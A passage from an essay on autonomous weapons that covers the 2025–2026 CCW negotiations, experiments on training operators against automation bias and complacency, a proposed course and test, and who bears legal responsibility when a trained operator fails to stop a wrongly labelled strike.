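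From 2024 the CCW GGE on LAWS worked on a single draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025). Its 18 December version would require states to ensure that commanders and operators understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, partly through testing and partly through "appropriate guidance, training and instructions". The clause sets no course length or pass mark. A separate measure calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout the weapon's life, so good training alone would not meet both requirements.

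The draft's wording kept changing. At a consultation in January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants complained that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability had been removed. One delegation wanted to ban any system that did not allow meaningful human control. By July the draft again required predictability, reliability and traceability, and it described in some detail how people should exercise control. But the ICRC noted that the draft no longer included the restriction to military objectives by nature, which was still in the December version.

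The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. At the meeting, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the agreed elements included a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to ensure that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

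Formal support for a treaty broadened in the autumn. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiating, but the proposal failed. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

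At the conference, which ended on 21 November, governments gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk.

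### The case for existing law and national standards

Governments can oppose a new treaty and still accept legal limits on autonomous weapons. Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that human control is important for compliance. It saw no convincing reason for extra bans or restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye says the expert group's text does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

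Their position has some merit. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. The law protected the school in Minab before anyone drafted a rule about autonomous weapons. A government that ignores its existing duties may also ignore new ones, and if only careful governments joined a treaty, it would mainly restrict forces that already train their crews well.

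National standards are also easier to change than treaties. A service can rewrite its syllabus when new software arrives, while amending a treaty may require the consent of governments that are fighting each other. If the technology-minded experts of 2019 are right, a fixed ban could one day rule out a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. Russia argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, but it offered no evidence.

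Leaving control to each state can let standards slip without anyone outside noticing. The US Army cut its Patriot training after the 1991 Gulf War, and no treaty prevented it. Austria warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. A written ban on weapons that target people would at least give other governments a clear basis for objecting. A requirement for "appropriate" training gives them very little, because a state can call nearly any course appropriate.

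Some legal limits would also be hard to check. A software update can quickly change a drone's two-hour limit to ten hours, and an inspector looking at the drone will see no difference. Limits that depend on hardware are easier to verify. The HARM missile's short flight time, for example, is built into its hardware, and no software update will keep it in the air as long as a Harpy.

Governments that prefer national standards could answer their critics by publishing how many wrong targets their trained crews approve in tests, and how that number changes after the crews have spent months watching a reliable system. Russia did not provide these figures in September.

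## What experiments show about training against complacency

Figures like these would help to show whether training makes operators check a machine more often and catch more of its errors, which is the first question on which the four views disagree. Hawley expects the right kind of practice to help a lot, while researchers who would start by redesigning the operator's task expect months of quiet watches to undo the gains. Psychologists have tested several kinds of training, mostly on small groups of students. None of the experiments below put a trained crew in charge of a faulty weapon, so applying their results to weapons requires inference.

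### What the 2010 review concluded

Parasuraman and Manzey gave the best-known answer in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. They were reviewing earlier experiments, so their conclusion is only as strong as the training studies that existed by 2010. Those studies were small, and Manzey had helped run two of them, one with 24 students.

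"Prevent" also sets a high bar. A course that cut errors by three-quarters would not prevent automation bias, but any navy would want it.

Some older results were more encouraging than the conclusion suggests. Skitka's comparison of individuals and pairs, described earlier, also tested training. Participants taught about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer errors of commission, but they missed unannounced events as often as everyone else. This may be because trained people can question a wrong instruction, but nothing on the screen prompts them to check for an event the machine has missed.

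### Experiencing failures during training

Trainees can also see the machine fail for themselves. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared this with a warning alone. Their 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. To check the aid, students had to click on tank levels, gas flows and other readings, each of which disappeared after ten seconds, so the clicks recorded how much each student checked. Students also had to write down a reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at random, tasks which competed for their attention.

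All the students first spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid. The researchers warned everyone that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then worked perfectly through ten practice faults. For the other half, it failed to announce two of the ten, and the experimenter gave them feedback on what they had detected and missed. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

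| Measure | Warning only | Warning and two missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault, with the aid silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Students who accepted the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

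The benefit was large at the first unannounced fault. The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other, a gap that chance would seldom produce. But the groups were so small that one more mistake would have moved either figure by nine or ten percentage points.

The benefit had disappeared by the second unannounced fault because the warned group had caught up. One failure during the test had apparently taught those students what the others had learned during practice. The training therefore let students experience their first surprise failure in the classroom rather than in the test. This matters little in a spacecraft simulation, but the first failure an air-defence operator sees might be the system identifying an airliner as a threat.

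The training did not reduce errors of commission. Most students in both groups accepted the false diagnosis, although the aid had already missed two faults for all of them during the test. About 80% of those who accepted it had not opened all the readings they needed, while the rest had opened every one and still followed the aid. Students who rejected the false diagnosis had checked more carefully during the first nine faults, opening 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% among those who accepted it.

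Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had tried the opposite training in 2006, with an aid that gave false diagnoses during practice. Trainees afterwards checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they did not check the system any more often when the aid was silent. In both experiments, people learned to check the function that had failed during training.

Bahner and colleagues see this as a sign that people can tell reliable functions from unreliable ones, which calibrated trust requires. They suggest that trainees need to experience failures of every main function. For a weapon, that would mean separate practice with tracks the radar misses, wrong labels, stale positions and the other failures in the syllabus. An operator who had practised only with missed tracks might still accept a false "hostile" label.

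Neither result shows how long the lesson lasts. In the 2008 experiment, students took the test in the same session as the training. An operator would have to remember the lesson after months of watching a machine that is nearly always right.

### Having to justify decisions

In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors of omission and commission when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This seems to conflict with the research on hiring tools mentioned earlier, in which stressing users' responsibility for the final decision did not help. The difference may be that people prepare more carefully when they expect to explain a decision to somebody than when they are only told the decision is theirs.

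If so, an instructor could ask a trainee what evidence supported a few of the labels they accepted during a simulated watch, without saying in advance which labels would come up. But if instructors always ask why a launch was late and never why a label went unchecked, trainees have a reason to check less.

### Knowledge of AI

Many military courses teach about AI in general, and a little of this knowledge may make people rely more on machines. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

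The researchers combined scores for each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

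The survey measured what people already knew and did not test any training. Switching also measures reliance rather than error, because some of the advice was right. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there is little data at the top of the scale. Still, the curve is a reason to be wary of a one-day introduction to AI. Such a course might move an operator from the cautious bottom of the scale to the trusting middle, and its organisers would not notice unless they tested how the operator used advice afterwards.

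Job experience offers mixed protection against complacency. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow it. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

### West Point cadets

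Few experiments on automation bias have tested military personnel. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe their study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university.

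The cadets were less likely than the civilians to follow wrong advice from the AI. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of their answers, compared with 9.0% for civilians. These percentages are calculated from all answers in those rounds, including those given when the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the chance of following it at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

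Cadets also considered how well the source of the advice had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the source as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' caution could not help them in the experiment, because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. It should help with a real weapon, provided that operators have the test results.

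The cadets, however, appeared to reject correct advice about as often as the civilians did (44.4% and 45.1%). Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice. But these figures may not measure rejection, because the researchers counted a rejection whenever the AI was right and the cadet did not switch answers. That count probably includes many cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if the researchers included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). It is therefore unclear whether cadets reject too much good advice.

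The study compares cadets with civilians and does not test a training course. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The civilians had answered the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. Cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft. The civilians identified 52%, hardly better than guessing, so they had less reason to stand by their own answers. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but they accept that they cannot prove training caused it. The experiment also tested only errors of commission and lasted about 12 minutes, too short for anyone to grow complacent.

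### Seven ways to train, compared

The table combines these results with experiments from earlier sections. "Transfer" means that a gain in one function or setting carries over to another.

| Method | Error it reduces | Does the gain last or transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| General warnings | Little sign of a reduction in either kind | Most students who had only a warning overlooked the first unannounced fault |
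| Explained failures | Commission | Did not transfer to errors of omission |
| Experienced failures | Omission, after missed faults in training; false diagnoses in training increased checking of diagnoses | Seen on the day of training; did not transfer between functions |
| Variable reliability | Omission | Seen while reliability kept changing; untested as preparation for a steady system |
| Manual practice at intervals | Omission | Probably has to continue on watch |
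| Team cross-checks | Neither, in pairs of students | Unknown for trained crews |
| Refresher courses | Unknown | None of these experiments tested one |

The evidence on variable reliability comes from the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Instructors could copy its switches between high and low reliability in a simulator. Trainees who have seen the same console work well in one session and badly in the next may be slower to assume that it will keep working well after a good week. It is uncertain whether they would still be as cautious after a year without problems.

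*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model that reproduces several laboratory findings, including that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. Bahner's students had spent four hours finding faults by hand, and most of them still accepted the false diagnosis later. Manual work only at the start of a course may teach the skill without creating the habit of using it. Hiding the labels of some distant tracks during a watch, as suggested earlier, would keep operators practicing.

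Cross-checking by a teammate failed among Skitka's pairs of students, but it might work in a trained crew if the second person judged the track before seeing the machine's label or the first person's answer. The crew would then at least have two separate judgements, though it may not have time for this.

The argument for refresher courses is that skills fade and software changes. Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, who work on training for the US Navy, write in *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (2020) that operators may need continuing training as automated systems gain new abilities. They also describe a well-documented problem in aviation, where people who learn about automation in the classroom often cannot apply that knowledge in the aircraft. Refresher training at the console therefore seems likely to work better than another lecture.

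### How many failures to plant

When a system is reliable, most trainees will not see enough failures by chance to learn from them. Suppose a system fails once in 200 runs, and each trainee completes 100. The chance that a trainee never sees a failure is (199/200)<sup>100</sup>, or 61%. In a class of 20, about 12 people would qualify without having seen the system fail.

More practice is a slow way to expose trainees to failures. A trainee would need 598 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the failures were equally divided between missed tracks and wrong labels, a 95% chance of seeing both kinds would take about 1,470 runs, or 245 hours at ten minutes a run. Instructors can instead plant two failures of each kind in an afternoon.

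Planting too many failures in a course would give trainees a false idea of how often the system fails. It could also lead them to neglect the automation. Parasuraman and Riley point out in *Humans and Automation* that false alarms commonly have this effect.

Suppose a quick check makes 90% of wrong labels look suspicious, but also 5% of correct ones. The chance that a suspicious label is wrong depends on how often the system errs. The table shows what a trainee would conclude if they assumed the system fails as often in real use as it did in training.

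| Wrong labels in training | How likely a suspicious label would seem to be wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (the real rate) | 8% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 82% |

A trainee from the course with 20% wrong labels would feel justified in overriding every suspicious label. On a real system that makes 10,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, this operator would stop 45 errors but also override about 498 correct decisions, or 11 for every error caught. Some of those overrides would veto launches against real missiles. An operator who knew the real error rate would look for a second source before acting, if there was time.

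The harm may be smaller than this. In Bahner's experiment the aid missed 20% of the practice faults, yet trainees did not start to distrust its diagnoses. But the researchers did not report how often people intervened needlessly, so their results cannot rule out the problem.

Instructors also face pressure to increase trainees' trust in the system. Anania and colleagues report that in 2012 the Defense Science Board recommended training that would "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". The easiest way to build trust is to show the system working, which is also how complacency develops. It would be better to have trainees estimate the system's failure rate at the end of the course and compare their answers with the test data.

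A reasonable compromise is to plant a few failures of each kind close together, tell trainees that this failure rate is artificial, and then run long sessions at the real rate. Nobody has shown that people can avoid confusing the two rates.

### A course that fits the evidence

The course below would be part of the wider programme that Hawley recommends. Most of the experimental support comes from students in civilian simulations, so we can only infer that even the best-supported parts would work for weapon operators.

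| Part of the course | What trainees do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Identify tracks with the machine's labels turned off | Inference; Bahner's students all did similar work, so its effect is unknown |
| Planned failures | Meet each main kind of failure at least twice, with feedback | Experiments, tested on the same day |
| Explanation | Learn why the system fails and how automation bias works | One experiment, for errors of commission only |
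| Long sessions | Supervise at the real failure rate while answering the radio and keeping the log | Inference from the 1993 experiment, in which people missed failures only when other tasks competed |
| Questioning | Justify a random sample of accepted labels to an instructor | Experiment on accountability; the random sample is inference |
| Practice on watch | Identify some tracks by hand, and return to the simulator every few months | Laboratory support for returning control; the timing is inference |

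The planned failures should come early, before trainees have seen the system at its best. The 2024 study of automation bias by Kahn and colleagues cites research on drivers that supports this order. Drivers who started with a more capable system tended to carry their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. Drivers who learned a system only by using it, without training, could begin to misuse it after a few trips. Applying findings about cars to weapons, and findings about different systems to different sessions on one system, is again inference.

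The test needs two parts, because one session can't measure both skill and complacency. The first part would measure whether operators can recognise an error and respond correctly. An examiner could include 20 wrong labels among several hundred right ones and require the operator to stop at least 16 in time. Someone who normally catches 90% of errors would pass 96% of the time, while someone who catches half would pass less than 1% of the time. If the test had only one wrong label, the weaker operator would pass half the time.

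The examiner must also count the correct labels the operator vetoes, since an operator who vetoed everything would stop all 20 errors. To pass, the operator should also take the follow-up steps the syllabus sets for each kind of failure.

This first part cannot detect complacency, because an operator who expects 20 errors will look for them. At a real error rate of one in 200, the examiner would need 4,000 labels to include that many. The second part should therefore be a long, quiet session with the usual radio calls and very few errors, or none. The examiner would score checking rather than errors caught, as Bahner and colleagues did, by recording the share of relevant evidence the operator opened before each deadline. Every label then provides data, even if the machine makes no errors.

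Only labels that the operator had time to check should count. The pass mark would have to come from trials with real crews. In Bahner's experiment, people who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the evidence, but that figure comes from a few students working on a spacecraft task. Checking is also not enough on its own, since some students opened every reading and still accepted the diagnosis. An operator should therefore have to pass both parts of the test. A good class average cannot replace individual passes, because Parasuraman and Riley stress that people differ widely in how they use automation.

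The second part could end with one wrong label or one missed track that the operator does not expect. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the effects of wrong and missing advice at the first failure after a long run of correct automation. An armed force could learn little about one operator from one such failure, but it could judge how well its course works from the results of a hundred operators.

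The timing of the test matters as much as its content. On the last day of a course, operators have just practised with failures and are probably as careful as they will ever be. Repeating the test three months later, after many watches with a reliable system, would show how much of that care remained. If checking had fallen by half, the force could hold refreshers more often or change the task, then test again.

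The same retest could provide the missing military evidence. An armed force could randomly assign operators to the old course or the new one and compare them after three months. If 50% of operators from the old course and 30% from the new one missed a planted failure, the trial would need about 93 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 186 is smaller than the number of cadets who took the aircraft test at West Point.

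## Who is responsible when a trained operator does not intervene

An operator could pass both parts of that test and still miss a wrong label that gets people killed. The four views disagree again about who should answer for those deaths. Hawley objected to reprimanding the Patriot tactical director for acting as the Army had taught. Horowitz would hold the commander who sent the weapon accountable. People who put redesign first have reason to ask who built a console so hard to use in time, and some supporters of legal limits fear that nobody will be held responsible.

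Suppose that, during a war, a supervised air-defence system labels a small passenger aircraft "hostile" and starts a ten-second countdown. The operator finished the training course three months ago and holds a valid certificate. A side panel, which takes about eight seconds to check, shows that the aircraft is sending a civilian code and climbing along an air route. The operator glances at the label, does not open the side panel and lets the countdown run out. The missile kills all 19 civilians on board.

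Nobody knows how a court would treat a trained operator who does not intervene. Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or AI targeting systems. Lawyers have to reason from rules that governments wrote with human attackers in mind.

### An operator who pressed nothing

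An operator who failed to intervene but did not fire the missile is difficult to prosecute, whatever their state of mind. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that the war crimes provisions on unlawful attacks describe acts, not failures to act. However, according to Opinio Juris' *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), most national legal systems treat failing to prevent harm as equivalent to causing it if the person had a legal duty to intervene.

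In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Bo argues that, in at least some cases, even someone with a duty to stop an attack can't be criminally responsible for failing to do so unless they could supervise the weapon, intervene and stop it. In the example, an operator who opens the panel within two seconds can finish the check. If a radio call takes up the first three seconds, the operator can only veto blindly or trust the label. A veto button on the console therefore doesn't prove that the operator was able to act.

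Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that an attack is always the act of the weapon's user, the operator or commander who decides to use it, even when it strikes something the user did not intend. This avoids much of the problem. If the system had been in semi-automatic mode, the operator would have approved the launch, which would be an act in the ordinary sense. But a prosecutor would still have to prove what the operator knew or intended.

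### What the operator knew and intended

*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) explains that an operator who sees that the machine is wrong and deliberately lets it fire has acted intentionally and could be guilty of a war crime. An operator who trusts the machine too much, by contrast, honestly believes the target is military.

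Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person generally commits a crime only with intent and knowledge. The crime of attacking civilians requires that the person meant to target civilians. ICC judges have sometimes treated an attack's indiscriminate nature as evidence of that intent, but the defendant must at least have known that civilians were in the targeted area. The operator in the example thought the aircraft was an enemy, so Coco would expect the operator to have had neither intent nor knowledge.

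The operator could also plead a mistake of fact. Under the ICC's rules, the mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable, though judges may treat a very unreasonable belief as a sign that the defendant is lying. Research on automation bias could help the defence because it explains how a competent person can sincerely believe a system's label when the evidence contradicts it.

The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed a wider reading of knowledge that would include wilful blindness, in which a person realises something is very probably true and avoids confirming it so that they can deny knowing it. No ICC judgment has adopted this reading for such cases. It would not cover an operator who left the panel closed out of habit, and even a wilfully blind operator might not have intended to attack civilians.

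Some courts do not require intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, following the Red Cross commentary on the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A person is reckless if they accept the possibility of a result without being certain of it. National law may go further and punish negligence, which is taking an unjustifiable risk without necessarily noticing it.

Coco treats complacency and automation bias together as forms of overtrust. The table applies his reasoning to the example by separating the two.

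| Mental state | What a prosecutor must prove | Complacent operator, who never opened the panel | Biased operator, who opened it and still believed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The operator meant to attack civilians | Missing | Missing |
| Knowledge | The operator knew the aircraft was civilian | Missing | Probably missing, if the belief was honest |
| Recklessness | The operator saw that the label might be wrong and accepted the risk | Present only if the operator had doubts | Easier to argue, because the panel gave grounds for doubt; missing if the operator did not register them |
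| Negligence | The operator fell below the standard of a reasonable person | Possible | Possible |

Coco concludes that an operator who approves a machine's wrong target, or fails to correct it, can be criminally responsible only for offences that require no more than negligence or "inadvertent recklessness", meaning unjustified risk-taking that the person is unaware of. The prosecutor would also have to prove the offence's other elements. Earlier in the article, Coco accepts that the Yugoslavia tribunal's broader standard could reach people who foresaw the error and had reason to be more careful, although his conclusion, read alone, seems to excuse an operator who suspected an error and let the missile go.

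A charge of causing excessive civilian harm would be no easier to prove. The operator might face this charge if the target had been a real enemy drone flying close to the passenger aircraft. The ICC's rules would then require proof that the operator had actually judged the harm excessive, and someone who never noticed the passengers made no such judgement.

### How training changes the standard

To decide whether an operator was reckless, a sensible court would ask what the operator knew about the particular label in the conditions at the time. Knowing that labels are sometimes wrong should not be enough, because every trained operator knows that. If it were enough, any trained operator who missed an error would be reckless, while an untrained colleague who made the same mistake might not be.

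Good training can count against an operator who does not intervene, because it can show that they knew the risk. An operator who had learned that half of all "hostile" labels may be wrong on a quiet patrol, and accepted one there without checking it, would have taken a known risk. Accepting a label unchecked would be much easier to defend during a mass attack, when most "hostile" labels are right.

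Negligence depends on what a reasonable operator would have done in the same ten seconds. Under English law, the test is whether the person took an unjustifiable risk, while the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal laws, requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. Investigators could replay the engagement to 50 other certified operators. If 30 of them also let the countdown run out, the first operator's conduct would be hard to call a gross deviation, but if only two did, the case for negligence would be much stronger. Operators would probably be more careful in the replay than they are on watch.

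The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of participants let a partly automated car drive straight into an object. The result is little guide to the right standard for weapon crews, who should do better than drivers, but it is a reason not to treat every missed intervention as exceptional carelessness.

### The commander

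Many people expect the commander to be held responsible if the operator is not. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander who fails to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes can be guilty of them. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) sets out three conditions: the commander had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know about the crime, and did not take necessary and reasonable measures against it.

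The doctrine also requires that a subordinate committed a complete crime, including its mental element. If the operator honestly mistook the passenger aircraft for an enemy, there may be no such crime for which the commander can be held responsible. The ICC can convict a military commander who "should have known" of a crime, which is a lower standard than it applies to the operator, but this standard cannot support a conviction if the operator's complacency means that no crime took place.

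Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have tried to close this gap by treating the weapon as the subordinate and its unlawful attack as the crime. Spadaro rejects this because command is a relationship between people. Commanders can train, promote, discipline and punish soldiers, but a weapon cannot fear punishment or use common sense. Coco calls the proposal a minority position without support in practice or case law. Spadaro has the better argument, since a commander withdraws a faulty weapon just as they would any other faulty equipment.

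Commanders can still be responsible for their own acts. A commander who ordered automatic mode intending to shoot down passenger aircraft would be guilty whatever the operator believed. The duty to prevent crimes also applies before anything goes wrong, and includes training soldiers and building a culture in which they follow the law. If the commander in the example had seen reports that operators were accepting labels in under two seconds and had done nothing, that would be a serious failure to supervise them, but it might not lead to a conviction.

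After the deaths, the commander must find out what happened and, if there are signs of a crime, act on them or refer the case to the competent authorities. Disciplining the operator and closing the case would not meet that duty if the commander's own order to use automatic mode near an air route was part of the cause. Somebody outside the chain of command should examine that order.

### The state, the developers and the reviewers

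A state cannot easily avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. Gaeta argues that whatever an autonomous weapon does in the hands of a state's armed forces counts as an act of the state, even if the user did not intend the strike. Otherwise, she warns, it could become almost impossible to establish that a state had broken the rules on attacks.

That settles whose act it was, but not whether it was unlawful. The government could reply that its forces had done everything feasible to identify the aircraft. The victims' lawyers would then ask why it had put an automatic system beside an air route and given the operator only two seconds more than a check takes. A finding against the state could bring the families compensation without proof of what the operator was thinking. But it would not punish anyone, and an officer who expects the treasury to pay has little personal reason to be careful.

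Developers are harder to prosecute for war crimes. Gaeta explains that these crimes must be connected to an armed conflict, while programmers usually work in peacetime. Bo has argued that programmers could be responsible if they could understand and foresee the risk of a crime, because their choices continue to control the weapon after somebody activates it. Gaeta's objection is strongest for software finished years before the war. It is weaker for a developer who sends a new version to the front every week, because that developer is working on that conflict.

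The people who approved the weapon also had a duty to look for unlawful effects. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Gaeta considers, only as a hypothesis, whether individual reviewers could be criminally responsible for seriously violating that duty. In the example, a reviewer who never asked whether ten seconds was enough did poor work but probably did not commit a war crime under present law.

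Kevin Jon Heller, whose article Bo was answering, doubts that autonomous weapons pose a special problem here. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank commits no war crime either, so Heller would worry only if autonomous weapons left a larger responsibility gap than human soldiers do. Bo replies that we should not accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that the two gaps cannot be cleanly compared because people and machines influence each other's errors. Heller is right that the operator deserves the same treatment as the soldier. But the soldier's mistake usually ends with one attack, while every battery with the same software could misidentify the next passenger aircraft in the same way. Excusing the operator is easier to accept if someone is required to find and correct the shared fault.

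### The moral crumple zone

An operator who does not intervene may often avoid criminal liability, but the public will probably still blame them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people hold the person closest to a failure responsible even though that person had little control over the system. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", protecting the technology's reputation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

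Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in one of the tanks, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters. Coverage of the Air France 447 crash also focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the speed sensors on this model could ice up and had begun to replace them, but the crew's aircraft still had the old ones.

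The pattern appeared again after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Days later, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. A preliminary federal report later found that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that its automatic braking had been disabled. The safety driver may also have been watching a video, so it was reasonable to blame her in part, but Elish objects to an account that considers only the driver's fault.

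Operators are not always blamed for a machine's failure. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the public learned of it only after months of inquiry had implicated the manufacturer. The operator in the air-defence example is much more exposed to blame, because the deaths would be news within hours and the operator could have seen the evidence with one click.

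Elish writes about how people assign blame, mainly in the United States, rather than about legal liability, so her cases do not contradict Coco's conclusion. A court could acquit the operator after newspapers had named them and the armed forces had ended their career. Bo fears that courts may make the same mistake by holding operators responsible out of proportion to their control.

Training can make this worse. Elish observes that, for certification purposes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to do so, the only fault under that standard is human. A weapon's developer could likewise argue that the system in the example worked correctly because it displayed the label and gave a trained operator the promised ten seconds to object.

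The armed force could complete that defence by producing the operator's training certificate as proof that the operator knew labels could be wrong and had learned how to check them. Even a one-hour course that ended with a signature could give the force a good deal of legal protection in this way, although it would add almost nothing to the operator's ability to intervene.

Under the pass mark proposed earlier, a candidate could miss four wrong labels in 20 and still qualify. The certificate therefore doesn't prove that an operator would catch every wrong label, and it is evidence that the force knew qualified operators would miss some. The operator's lawyer should ask for the score, the time allowed for each check and the results of any later retest.

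### Why personal accountability still matters

If operators can always blame the system, they have less reason to check it. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe accountability as a long-standing deterrent to harmful acts and worry that autonomous weapons create a "moral buffer" that weakens responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a long history of weapons that distance people from the harm they do, and denies that it fundamentally changes the moral structure of war. The comparison with older weapons can also help excuse the operator, since few people would blame a gunner for firing at wrong coordinates sent by an observer.

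Coco takes the incentive seriously and suggests that lawmakers consider punishing negligence, or even imposing strict liability, which requires no proof of mental state. Sentences would be lighter than for intentional crimes. In support, he cites the student experiment on accountability described earlier, but acknowledges that its finding is disputed. The students also had to justify their decisions only to a researcher, which is very different from an operator facing prison for how they acted during ten seconds of combat.

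Strict liability for operators would be a mistake because it would punish even someone who spent all ten available seconds checking a panel that showed false data. It could also distort operators' decisions, because someone who risks prosecution for a wrong launch but not for a wrong veto will tend to veto, even when the track may be a real missile. A limited negligence offence would be fairer. It would apply only if the operator had a clear duty, enough time and working equipment, and still failed to make a check that most qualified colleagues would have made.

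### Records that keep responsibility clear

Armed forces can settle much of this in advance. For each mode, a written order should name who identifies tracks, who can veto a launch and who decides to turn on automatic mode. In the example, the order might make the operator responsible for opening the panel when a track is near an air route, and the commander responsible for leaving automatic mode if there is too little time to open the panel. Without such an order, each could say after the shoot-down that they had relied on the other.

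The operator must also be told the weapon's known limits in writing, and have the authority to refuse automatic mode or stop it without asking permission. If the operator had warned that ten seconds was too short and the commander had insisted, a record of that exchange would move much of the responsibility to the commander. An operator who was free to stop the system but raised no concern would have a weaker defence.

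Coco suggests requiring operators to explain fully why they approved a target or did not veto it. Nobody can write that explanation during a ten-second countdown, so in fast engagements operators would have to give it afterwards, when poor memory or the wish to protect themselves may have changed their account. Automatic logs are therefore essential, as the recordings from USS Vincennes were.

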